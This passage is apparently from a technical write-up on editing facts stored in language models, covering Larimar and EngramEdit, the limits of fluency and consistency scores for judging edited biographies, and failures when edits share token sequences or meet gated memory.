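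In a similar test, Larimar could write each biography three times: with the correct readout, with no readout, and with another person's readout scaled to the same length. Annotators would count the true statements in each version. If Larimar wrote "Romsey" only with the correct readout, the memory must have supplied it.

### What the scores leave open for biographies

Neither the paper nor its appendices report a test on biographies or a measure of hallucination. The closest results are fluency and consistency scores for text that the edited models generated from CounterFact prompts.

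Fluency measures how varied the two-word and three-word sequences in a text are. EngramEdit scored 565, compared with 544 for the unedited model, so the edits did not make the model's text more repetitive. But fluency does not measure accuracy, so GPT-3's false account of Reynolds as a lawyer could score as well as a true account of him as a neurologist.

Consistency compares the words in the generated text with those in reference texts related to the new answer, giving more weight to rare words. It rose from 15.0 to 16.1 out of 100. Like ROUGE-L, it can rise even when the facts are wrong. Almost every edit succeeded on its own prompt, so the small rise may mean that the edits barely affected the longer text, but the measure is too crude to be sure.

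Li's results give some reason to doubt that long answers would work. On questions whose answers are long passages from a conversation, the largest of the small models had an F1 of 0.159 with facts written to its table and 0.338 with retrieved text in its prompt. F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, also overstated the table's performance on short answers. Li's basic method trained only the first token of each answer, and F1 gave credit for that token even when the rest was noise. When another language model judged the answers instead, retrieval scored higher than the table. Training the whole answer restored the table's lead on the larger models.

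Editing biographies would also mean storing many facts in the same embeddings. Suppose each word of "John Russell Reynolds" is one token. The longest sequence EngramEdit can change is then "of John Russell Reynolds", which appears in both "The birthplace of John Russell Reynolds" and "The profession of John Russell Reynolds". Both prompts therefore receive the same change, and the decoder has to recover both facts from it. If the two facts need different changes, no edit can satisfy both.

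After 5,000 edits on CounterFact, 433 facts shared a sequence with another fact, and 48 of them failed on their own edited prompts. Only one of the other 4,567 facts failed. Sharing would be more common in a set of corrections to one person's biography, because nearly every fact would contain the same name.

A gate could also interfere with edits in the DeepSeek and Qwen models. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate suppresses retrieved memory when that memory disagrees with the context. In the biography experiment, the prompts called Reynolds a lawyer, so a gate might suppress the embedding that held the correction. Li found that writing a fact raised the gate from 0.02 to 0.99 at the right place, but the prompts in that test did not contradict the stored facts. Cai and colleagues developed a version of their method for gated models, but tested EngramEdit only on LongCat.
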